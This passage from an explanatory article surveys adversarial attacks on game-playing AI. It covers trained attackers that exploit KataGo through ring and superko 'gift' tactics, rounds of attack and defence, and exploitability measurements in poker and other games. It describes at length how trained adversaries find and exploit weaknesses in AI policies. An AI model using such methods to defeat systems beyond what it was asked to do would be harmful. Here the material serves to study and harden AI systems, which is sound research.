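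### What a defence has to achieve

Tseng and colleagues define three measures of success. The first is whether the program avoids mistakes that people would not make. The program fails if a person of ordinary skill, playing a few moves in its place, would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win. An observer who can foresee the whole game chooses when the person takes over, but does not reveal what comes next. The turnaround must be intentional because some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can break up an attack by accident. They would lose this protection as they improved.

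The second measure is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. For a 50% win rate, this is at most the compute used to train the victim, since repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. Each successful attack gives an upper limit, but there may always be an untried attack that needs less compute.

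The third measure is how quickly extra search overcomes the weakness. More search helps a program against almost any opponent, so Tseng and colleagues compare the program's improvement against the attacker with its improvement against a copy of itself that has a fixed number of visits. If the program needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search is a poor remedy.

### KataGo's training on ring positions

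In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. They later added ring positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website.

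Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The first attacker that Tseng and colleagues retrained won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. They estimate that this network is superhuman from about 64 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games, and the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. But another retrained attacker, which builds larger rings, won 75% of games against that network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

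The December network already had the weakness to larger rings. The large-ring attacker won 35% of games against it at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker trained specifically against that network. KataGo therefore had several weaknesses at once, and each attacker had learned to exploit one of them.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, Wu explains why this happens. Rings vary in size, number of liberties, whether the group inside can survive, and many other ways, so the number of possible combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. It rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to rings well enough. An attacker that finds one winning pattern has little incentive to find others.

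An attacker wins 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits, so by the bound on win rates that network's exploitability is at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.94 for the 2022 network. These bounds don't establish that the true exploitability fell, because Tseng and colleagues stopped training the large-ring attacker while its win rate was still rising, when games against a deeply searching victim had come to need too much computation. The 47% result from 2023 gives no bound because it is below half, but a program with so little general skill would normally win almost no games.

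People could also still carry out these attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes how Pelrine copied both against the December 2023 network. The first took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits and required a very particular shape inside the ring, plus a distracting threat elsewhere at the right moment. The large-ring attack was easier: he won with it on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

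### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not use rings. They took a version of the original attacker from before it had learned to build rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. The attacker found what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position on the board. KataGo places a stone next to another of its own stones, and the attacker captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but it can't because this would return the board to its position before KataGo placed its stone. The attacker uses the delay to secure a second "eye", an empty point enclosed by its group. The opponent cannot fill both eyes at once, so a group that had looked dead survives.

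The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. In one of those wins, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It lost a large area through a gift at move 344, then lost the game because of a second gift at move 366.

KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. But Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions for these positions. He notes that the choice of superko rule hardly ever affects the best move, and that similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere. Older networks made the same error, so the training on rings probably did not cause it.

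Search fixes this weakness more easily than the weakness to rings because the harm comes only two or three moves later. Pelrine used the attack successfully when KataGo had one visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never made the mistake. After KataGo's developer added examples to the training games, the attacker lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The repair was quick, but training on rings alone would not have prevented the attack, and nobody knows how many other rare situations the network misjudges.

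### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's defence relied on people to notice a pattern and supply examples of it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both steps, starting from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained the victim with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved victim. They did not train a victim against the attacker from the ninth and last round, so it served as a test.

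The victims soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, and they could still beat earlier attackers. However, the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had changed the group inside the ring to a small diamond. All nine attackers used rings, and a person who could beat one would almost certainly know how to beat the others.

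Someone attacking a real program would not be able to practise on the victims from each round, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against only the final victim. One started from the same early version that had led to the gift attack, but this time it learned to build rings while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other started as the finished cyclic attacker and learned to pass on its first few turns. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

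The passing attacker is easy to stop once it is known. When it passes as Black, the victim could pass too and win immediately on White's extra points. A default KataGo setting prevents the victim from doing this, and switching the setting off defeats the attack. But Tseng and colleagues think the attacker would probably have found another way to win if the setting had been off during training.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds made the program harder to attack. They do not show that it is safe with that much search, because the ninth attacker still won more than half its games at that setting. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so an attacker whose training appears to have stalled might still succeed.

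The defence also came with a loss of general strength. With 4,096 visits each, the final hardened network lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it had started from, an Elo deficit of about 115 points. This creates another cycle, in which the 2022 network beats the hardened network, the hardened network beats the original attacker, and the original attacker beats the 2022 network. Some of the lost strength may come from the researchers' simplifications to KataGo's training rather than from the defence.

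### Replacing the convolutional network

The programs in the earlier attacks probably all used convolutional networks, whose layers pass information only between nearby points, a property Wu used to explain double counting. To test whether convolution was the cause of the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch within a single layer.

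The program learned only from games against itself. It won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. Their web page on the experiment, *Vision transformer*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that setting.

The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer-based program when it used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Since the weakness also appears without a convolutional network, the way convolution passes information between neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. Wu's idea about double counting could still be right, because a transformer might also learn to count wrongly.

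Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, which all these programs share and which rarely produces large rings. KataGo's improvement on the ring patterns it practised fits this explanation but does not test it directly. A direct test would require training the same network with and without a wider range of opponents. Their experiment also does not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem.

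### What attacks and defences cost

The table compares the compute used to train each attacker with the compute used to train its victim. The total includes the training of any earlier attacker that the researchers started from, while the additional compute covers only the training after that.

| Victim | Attacker | Total cost | Additional cost | Attacker's win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
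| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | 10% | 97% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 4.5% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 3.3% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 5.1% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring | 9% | 0.7% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round | 26% | 3.6% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
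| After nine rounds | Trained from early version | 5% | 4.4% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 9% | 0.7% | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 73% | 78% (65,536) |

(The original attacker's share is 10% here, rather than the 14% given by Wang and colleagues, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

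The attack on the vision transformer seems to take a lot of compute relative to the program's own training because the program trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's May 2024 network. The result helps to find the cause of the weakness, but it doesn't show that attacking transformers takes little compute.

Over the nine rounds, training the victims to stop known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. This doesn't give the defender the advantage, because a defender who wants to find weaknesses first must train attackers too. The defender must also find every weakness that matters, since an attacker needs only one.

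Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences increased the computation needed for an attack. Among the ring attacks that worked at 4,096 visits or more, the total rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original attacker to between about 3,400 and 7,300 for those trained against later versions of KataGo and the nine-round victim. However, these totals include all the computation used for earlier attackers, and some of that computation may have been unnecessary. Someone who already has an earlier attacker needs only the additional computation, which was just 293 GPU-days for the attack on the May 2024 network. That attack was also more successful than the previous one, so there is little sign that KataGo was becoming steadily harder to attack. The nine-round victim's results against the two newly trained attackers are better evidence of progress.

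None of the defended programs passed the human test, because a person taking over at the right moment could nearly always have avoided the loss. Extra search helped the programs a lot against some attackers, but it helped less against the strongest attackers than it did against copies of the programs themselves.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding more efficient ways to train many different attackers, or letting the victim keep learning during an attack. Another possibility, which they did not test in Go, is to train against a varied population of opponents from the start.

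### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. A larger type of network arrived in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because that would have required more engineering. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to correct blind spots continued through 2025. According to the same page, Go networks in general are weaker than usual in positions with very large groups or races to capture, so the developers evidently did not consider the problem solved.

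In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, describing the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project began switching self-play to them in late August, and one of them now has the highest rating on the project's website. In September, the developers said the transformers were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems.

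No known published study tests the 2025 or 2026 networks on ring positions or against a newly trained attacker. The networks' ratings can't substitute for such a test because they come from games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none was trained specifically to beat the one being rated.

Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo with a two-stone handicap in July 2026 doesn't show whether newer networks are still vulnerable to ring attacks either, since he won by playing ordinary Go. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these correspond roughly to visits, it was searching about as deeply as the May 2024 network did when it lost most of its games to the large-ring attacker. But the newer networks have had two more years of training and may judge rings much better.

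The vision transformer's losses suggest that the switch to transformers may not have solved the problem. But that program had far less training than KataGo's new networks and learned only from its own games, while KataGo has practised on ring positions since 2022. Researchers could start by playing the existing attackers against the new networks, which would take little compute. If the attackers lost, this would show only that KataGo can stop attacks it may already have trained on, so the researchers would then need to retrain the attackers against the new networks. In 2024, a few hundred GPU-days of retraining were enough to beat KataGo again.

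## Exploitability measured in poker and other hidden-information games

In a game as large as Go, researchers can only estimate a program's exploitability by training attackers. In one small form of poker that people play seriously, they can calculate it exactly, and in larger forms they have a test that takes little computation and finds some of it. Poker researchers also need such measurements more, because luck with the cards makes match results unreliable.

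### Why poker players have to bluff at random

Suppose there are two chips in the pot and one bet left to make. Alice's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and only she knows which. She can check, and the better hand takes the pot, or she can bet two chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching her bet.

If Alice bets only when she has the winning hand, Bob should always fold, and she gains an average of 1 chip. If she bets every time, Bob should always call. She then gains 4 chips with a winning hand and loses 2 with a losing one, which again averages 1 chip. If she bets all her winning hands and a random half of her losing ones, she averages 1.5 chips whatever Bob does. Without randomness, she can't average more than 1 chip against Bob's best reply.

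*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that optimal play in games with hidden information often requires random choices, whereas games without hidden information, such as chess and Go, always have an optimal strategy that never randomises.

Hidden cards also make it harder to search ahead. A Go program can judge a position from the board, but whether a poker player should call a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which the player can't see from the table. A poker program therefore has to work out how likely each hidden hand is, given how the players would have bet with it.

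### Thousandths of a big blind

Most of this research uses two-player Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. Players can fold, call or raise. Before the deal, one player must put the big blind into the pot, and the other must put in half as much.

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizeable. GPT-5 mini, which finished last in the language-model poker contest described earlier, lost about 950 mbb per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

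Measuring win rates precisely takes many hands. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against professionals and won 492 mbb a hand, with a 95% margin of error of 220 mbb. It would have needed about 5.4 million hands to reduce that margin to 20 mbb. Researchers can also reduce the noise by having programs replay the same deals from opposite seats, or by subtracting an estimate of each player's luck. Subtracting luck cut DeepStack's margin of error to 40 mbb. It also changed individual results considerably. The highest-placed professional won 515 mbb a hand from DeepStack, but after the adjustment DeepStack was ahead by 70 mbb a hand.

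Even a perfectly accurate match result would not measure exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always throwing rock ties on average with the equilibrium strategy.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Most of the strongest poker programs are designed to approximate an equilibrium, usually with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR starts with an arbitrary strategy for each player and improves both over repeated passes through the game. At every decision, it compares what each action would have earned with what the current strategy earned. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action.

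Suppose Alice has a losing hand and bluffs half the time, while Bob folds 70% of the time. A bluff earns her 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 chips on average, and a check earns nothing, so her current strategy earns 0.4. Her regret is +0.4 for betting and −0.4 for checking. CFR weights these regrets by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to her decision, then adds them to running totals from earlier passes.

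On the next pass, the player chooses each action a with probability

P(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ max(R(b), 0)

where R is an action's total regret and the sum covers all the available actions b. If the totals are 3 for a large bet, 1 for a small bet and −2 for a check, the player makes the large bet 75% of the time and the small one 25%. If no total is positive, every action gets an equal chance.

Bob updates his strategy in the same way. As Alice bluffs more, his regret for not calling grows, so he calls more often, which makes her bluff less. The latest strategies can keep cycling, as the self-play learner does in the disc game. But in a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each player's strategies over all the passes approaches an equilibrium. *OpenHoldem*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), gives an upper limit on the number of passes needed. The limit grows with the inverse square of the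 permitted error, so halving the error quadruples the limit.

### Solving a smaller game

CFR has to process every decision point in the game, and no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has more than 10^160 of them. For many years, programs instead solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction. They grouped hands of similar strength and potential, and allowed only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot and all the player's chips. This reduced the game to about 10^14 situations. During play, the program looked up its hand's group and treated the opponent's bet as one of the allowed sizes.

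Both simplifications can cause mistakes. A program that puts two hands in the same group has to play them the same way, even when it should call with one and fold the other. Replacing an unfamiliar bet with a familiar one, which is called translation, gives the opponent another opportunity to exploit the program.

Suppose Bob has prepared only for bets of two chips, which he should call half the time. Alice bets 2.8, and he still calls half the time, as if she had bet two. She stops bluffing and bets only her winning hands, gaining two chips when he folds and 4.8 when he calls, an average of 1.7 over all her hands. If Bob had adjusted to the larger bet by calling about 42% of the time, he would have limited her average to 1.58.

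In toy poker games, finer abstractions, which sort hands into more groups, can produce much more exploitable strategies than coarser ones. This can happen because an equilibrium of the abstracted game isn't necessarily close to an equilibrium of the full game.

### Exact measurements in limit hold'em

In limit hold'em, the rules fix the bet sizes, so there are only about 10^14 decision points. Even so, an ordinary best-response calculation was impractical because it had to go through the whole game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to avoid much of this work and divide the rest among many computers. Researchers could then calculate how much a program would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it.

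According to Moravčík and colleagues, these calculations showed no discernible relationship between programs' results against one another and their exploitability. Beating people did not guarantee low exploitability either. Polaris beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, but course slides from Swarthmore College report that it was exploitable for about a quarter of a big bet per hand. That is at least five times the margin that professionals consider sizeable.

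*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that the game was essentially solved. The team used a version of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero after each pass. This lets the program retry an action that has long done badly as soon as it does well, whereas the original method waits until the action has made up its whole deficit. The calculation took more than 900 years of processor time, and the finished strategy fills 11 terabytes.

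The strategy's remaining exploitability is below 1 mbb per hand, so an opponent who knew the whole strategy and replied perfectly would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. According to Swarthmore College's slides, the strategy would still have about a 5% chance of being ahead after a lifetime of games against such an opponent. The dealer has an advantage of about 100 mbb per hand, but this cancels out when the players alternate seats.

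The earlier limit on cycles applies here, with average winnings in place of win rates. No player can beat this strategy by more than 1 mbb a hand, so it cannot belong to a cycle in which each player beats the next by more than that.

### Local best response, step by step

No-limit hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple attacker called local best response (LBR). It needs to know how likely the program under test is to choose each action with every possible hand. LBR then plays ordinary hands against the program as follows:

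1. It starts by treating every pair of private cards as equally likely, apart from pairs that include a card it holds itself. There are 1,326 possible pairs in a full deck.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one.
3. When it is LBR's turn, it deals out every possible set of remaining public cards to calculate its chance of winning against those hands.
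4. It estimates the value of folding, calling and each bet it is allowed to make, assuming that neither player bets again, and chooses the best.

For example, suppose a fifth of the program's possible hands are strong, and it raises with 90% of those and 10% of the others. A raise then increases the chance that it has a strong hand from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

If W is LBR's chance of winning, the pot contains P chips and calling costs c, LBR values a call at

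W × P − (1 − W) × c

relative to folding. For a raise of a chips, it first calculates the chance F that the program folds, and its own chance of winning, W′, against the hands that would stay in. The value is

F × P + (1 − F) × [W′ × (P + a) − (1 − W′) × (c + a)]

Suppose the pot holds ten chips, and LBR has nothing to call and a 30% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 chips. If the program would fold to a bet of ten 60% of the time, and LBR would win 20% of the hands in which the program calls, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4 chips. LBR bets, even though it probably has the worse hand, because the program folds too many better hands.

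LBR is a legal way to play, so apart from sampling error, its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response and are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The bound can be far too low because LBR doesn't plan ahead. Against a player who always calls, the best strategy is to wait for all the public cards and then bet everything with the better hand. With 200 big blinds each, this wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR wins only 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even though later cards may change that. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 49.

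### Programs that lose more than they would by folding

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb per hand for different choices of bets and different rounds in which it started betting.

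| Program | 56 bet sizes, from round 1 | 56 bet sizes, from round 3 | Pot-sized or all-in bets, from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 | 4,040 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 | 3,852 |
| Slumbot | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 2,597 |
| Four actions, all hands distinct | 1,607 | 2,403 | −536 |

At LBR's best settings, each competition program lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 mbb of one another. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third. (Lisý and Bowling could not get the winner in time to test it, but expected it to be highly exploitable.)

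The results also show how much a lower bound can depend on the attacker. When LBR could bet from the first round, the two Hyperborean programs seemed less exploitable than a player who always folds. When LBR had to wait until later rounds to bet, the measured exploitability was about eight times as large.

The last column helps separate the two kinds of mistake. The competition programs' abstractions nearly always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the programs did not have to translate them. LBR's winnings in that column must therefore come mainly from how the programs grouped their cards.

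The program that distinguished every hand did not have this problem. LBR lost to it when limited to the bet sizes in the program's strategy, but won 2,403 mbb a hand with other sizes. When the program chose at random between nearby sizes in its strategy, instead of always using the same one, LBR still won 1,981 mbb a hand. A program with limited memory can keep more detail about either cards or bets, and LBR exposed large weaknesses in both cases.

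Slumbot and Act1 differed by less than 20 mbb per hand when they played each other, which Moravčík and colleagues describe as statistically indistinguishable from zero. They put Slumbot's exploitability 1,300 mbb per hand higher than Act1's. The gap varies with the test. LBR won about 1,420 more from Slumbot than from Act1 with pot-sized and all-in bets, but only about 460 more with 56 bet sizes. The largest losses found for each program differ by about 720. None of these figures establishes the true gap, because each is a difference between two lower bounds. Still, their match result did not show that either program could lose thousands of mbb per hand.

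An opponent can exploit such weaknesses without LBR's complete knowledge of the program. Li and colleagues wrote a program from rules supplied by skilled players, and it beat Slumbot by 57 mbb over 100,000 hands. That is a good win by human standards but tiny compared with what LBR had won from the 2016 version. Most of the weakness may matter only against an opponent that looks for it.

### What a failed attack says about DeepStack

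DeepStack avoids translating bets by computing a new strategy each time it acts. It starts from the actual cards and bets and uses CFR to solve a small part of the game ahead, with neural networks estimating the results beyond that part. To keep its decisions consistent, it stores the probability that it would have reached the current position with each of its possible hands, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each of theirs.

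Thirty-three professionals played against DeepStack, and 11 finished the full 3,000 hands. After adjusting for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, by a statistically significant margin in 10 cases. Local best response (LBR) lost to DeepStack under every setting tried, by between 383 and 775 milli-big-blinds per hand.

Those losses show only that DeepStack's exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every strategy. The program with four actions also beat LBR, by 536 mbb, when LBR used only pot-sized and all-in bets. But a full best response limited to the same bets won 90 mbb from that program, and LBR itself won thousands when it used other bets. Moravčík and colleagues say that their tests do not prove DeepStack flawless, and that finding its weaknesses would take a more sophisticated search. A policy trained against DeepStack, like those Timbers and colleagues used in Go, would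 be a stronger test.

DeepStack also has a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't cover the program that played the professionals. If the networks' estimates are wrong by less than ε and each calculation uses T passes of CFR, then exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The theorem assumes that the program considers every possible bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considered only a few, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds.

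LBR also lost, by over 335 mbb a hand, to a program that Li and colleagues trained by playing it against its own earlier versions. They take this as evidence of low exploitability, but it is better evidence that the program avoids the faults LBR finds in older programs, since LBR can't plan a bluff or a trap over several rounds.

### Libratus and commercial solvers

Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professional poker specialists in January 2017. Early in a hand, it used a strategy computed for a simplified version of the game, called an abstraction. Near the end, it recalculated its strategy for the actual situation. This kind of recalculation can avoid making the whole strategy more exploitable, but it doesn't correct mistakes from earlier in the hand. The victory doesn't put an upper limit on how much a best response could win against Libratus, and no known published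 test measures its exploitability in the full game.

Commercial solvers, which players use to study, usually work on a situation that the user describes by choosing the possible hands and permitted bet sizes. The solver looks for an equilibrium of that smaller game and can then report how much a best response would gain, often as a percentage of the pot. This figure can be a real guarantee, but only for the game the user described. Similarly, the four-action program was exploitable for 90 mbb within its own bet sizes, but for at least 2,403 mbb when opponents could use others. A low figure from a solver therefore doesn't guarantee safety against an unfamiliar bet, or against an opponent who reaches the situation with different hands.

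Using a solver does not automatically make a player hard to exploit. The player has to remember the strategy, apply it to similar situations and randomise in the right proportions, and can make mistakes at each step.

### More than two players

With three or more players, even an exact equilibrium loses its guarantee, as in the earlier heads-or-tails game. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can choose strategies from different equilibria and the combination will still be an equilibrium, but with more players it may not be. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em, but no comparable theorem limits how much it could lose.

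Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in *Beyond Reasoning* using a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player has three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times one digit appears across all hands, and each must raise the previous bid or challenge it. A player whose bid all the others challenge can raise it once. If the final bid is correct, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent. Otherwise, the bidder pays each opponent one unit.

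Their program, Solly, learned through self-play. The researchers saved versions of it at different points in training and trained attackers against each, with separate attackers for each seat. In the three-player game, an attacker faced two copies of Solly. Attackers averaged about 1.0 units a round against a very early version, but only about 0.25 against much later ones. (Winning every round with a successful bid would earn two units.)

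The attackers received the same amount of training, so the fall suggests that Solly became harder to exploit. Dewey and colleagues call the scores lower bounds. A larger attacker did no better, which makes it less likely that network size limited the attackers, but a different training method might still produce stronger ones.

In the two-player game, the attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly, for a profit of 12 units per 100 hands. Experienced human players won 52% of their 100 hands, for a profit of four units with a standard error of ten. The attacker may have been better than the humans at beating Solly, but the human sample is too small to tell.

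The three-player attack also pitted only one attacker against two copies of Solly, so it didn't test whether two opponents could work together against one, a danger that two-player games don't have. In a preliminary test of Solly against two copies of OpenAI's o3 model, one copy gained about 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost three. Dewey and colleagues think the copies were unintentionally helping each other, because each treated the other's bids as honest information about its hand. Solly's loss was small, but two attackers trained together might make it lose much more.

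### Even matches and uneven defences in a card game

The card game Legends of Code and Magic provides another comparison between head-to-head results and exploitability. Players build decks, then battle with them without seeing the opponent's hand. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tested the battle stage, giving both players identical decks. The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a neural network and does not search.

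Rubin's program searches by guessing the hidden cards many times and looking for a plan that does well on average across these samples, evaluating each sample as if all the cards were visible. This is unsound in theory because the search can assume that a player will act differently in situations the player cannot tell apart. This shortcut might make a program stronger against ordinary opponents but easier to exploit. To test this, Rubin trained attackers against fixed versions of both programs until the attackers stopped improving.

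| Program under attack | Win rate against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% |

Attackers' win rates against the first two programs differ by 28 percentage points, even though the programs look evenly matched. If there are no draws and the players take turns going first, the earlier bound implies an exploitability of at least 0.80 for ByteRL and at least 0.24 for the program with 16 samples.

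However, the match is less even than it looks in the table, because the two win rates in each search row come from different settings. The version that won 50.5% used 64 samples and assumed the opponent's deck could contain any of the available cards. The version that faced the attacker used 16 samples and knew the opponent's deck. With that knowledge, Rubin's program won 59.6% against ByteRL, so knowing the deck may explain some of its advantage against attackers.

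The attacker won more often against the program with 64 samples than with 16, but with only two settings, this could be an accident of training. The attackers' win rates are also lower bounds, and search may have made the programs harder for this method to learn against without removing weaknesses that another attacker could find. Rubin's program beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games under the official time limit and without knowing the opponent's deck. That version used up to 384 samples, and Rubin did not train an attacker against it.

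## Training against many opponents or towards an equilibrium

Most of the programs beaten by trained attackers learned largely by playing against themselves, and rarely met the situations that the attackers later created. One possible remedy is to train a program against a wider range of opponents. Another is to change self-play so that it settles near an equilibrium, which would leave little to exploit. Researchers have used both methods to build very strong players, but they have seldom trained new attackers to check whether those players are hard to exploit.

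### Fictitious play and response oracles

In each round of fictitious play, a method from 1951, the learner finds a best response to the average of all its strategies so far, then adds that response to the average. To play the average, a program picks one of these strategies at random before each game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exploitability of the average falls towards zero in two-player zero-sum games.

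Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner starts with rock and settles ties by choosing the throw it has used less.

| Round | New strategy | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |
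| 6 | Scissors | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6 |

After round 3, rock would lose 2/3 a throw against the average, while paper and scissors would each gain 1/3. The learner chooses scissors in round 4 because it has never used it. Each new strategy always makes the same throw, so its exploitability stays at 1 and only the average improves.

A later method, double oracle, weights the earlier strategies differently. It makes a payoff table of the strategies found so far, finds an equilibrium of that table and adds a best response to that equilibrium. Starting with rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so it then adds scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can beat that on average, so the method stops. It finishes after two additions, but the exploitability stays at 1 until scissors is added.

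An exact best response is out of reach in a large game, so policy-space response oracles (PSRO) train a neural network to find an approximate one. Each round has four steps:

1. Play the existing strategies against one another to fill in the payoff table.
2. Decide how often to use each strategy, for example by finding an equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new strategy against opponents drawn in those proportions.
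4. Add the new strategy to the table.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) describes PSRO as a generalisation of fictitious play and double oracle. PSRO becomes fictitious play when every earlier strategy gets equal weight in step 2.

Each round of PSRO requires a full training run, and a large game may need many rounds. The process can also stall when training fails to find a weakness that exists. The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go were similar to PSRO, and the last attacker still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.

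### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, then improved in a league of programs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite it as an example of training with a structured pool of opponents. The pool had three kinds of agent:

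- **Main agents** were the players that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against one another and against saved versions of all the agents in the league.
- **Main exploiters** trained to beat the current main agents and did not need to do well against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** trained against saved versions of the whole league, to find weaknesses that many agents shared.

DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to the version that imitated people, so that they would find new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting old ones. Saved copies of the exploiters stayed in the league, which made the main agents less likely to forget how to beat them.

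The league also gave agents more practice against opponents that they found difficult. If an agent beats an opponent a fraction w of the time, one of the league's rules gives that opponent a weight of

(1 − w)^p

where a larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. Fictitious play would give each a third.

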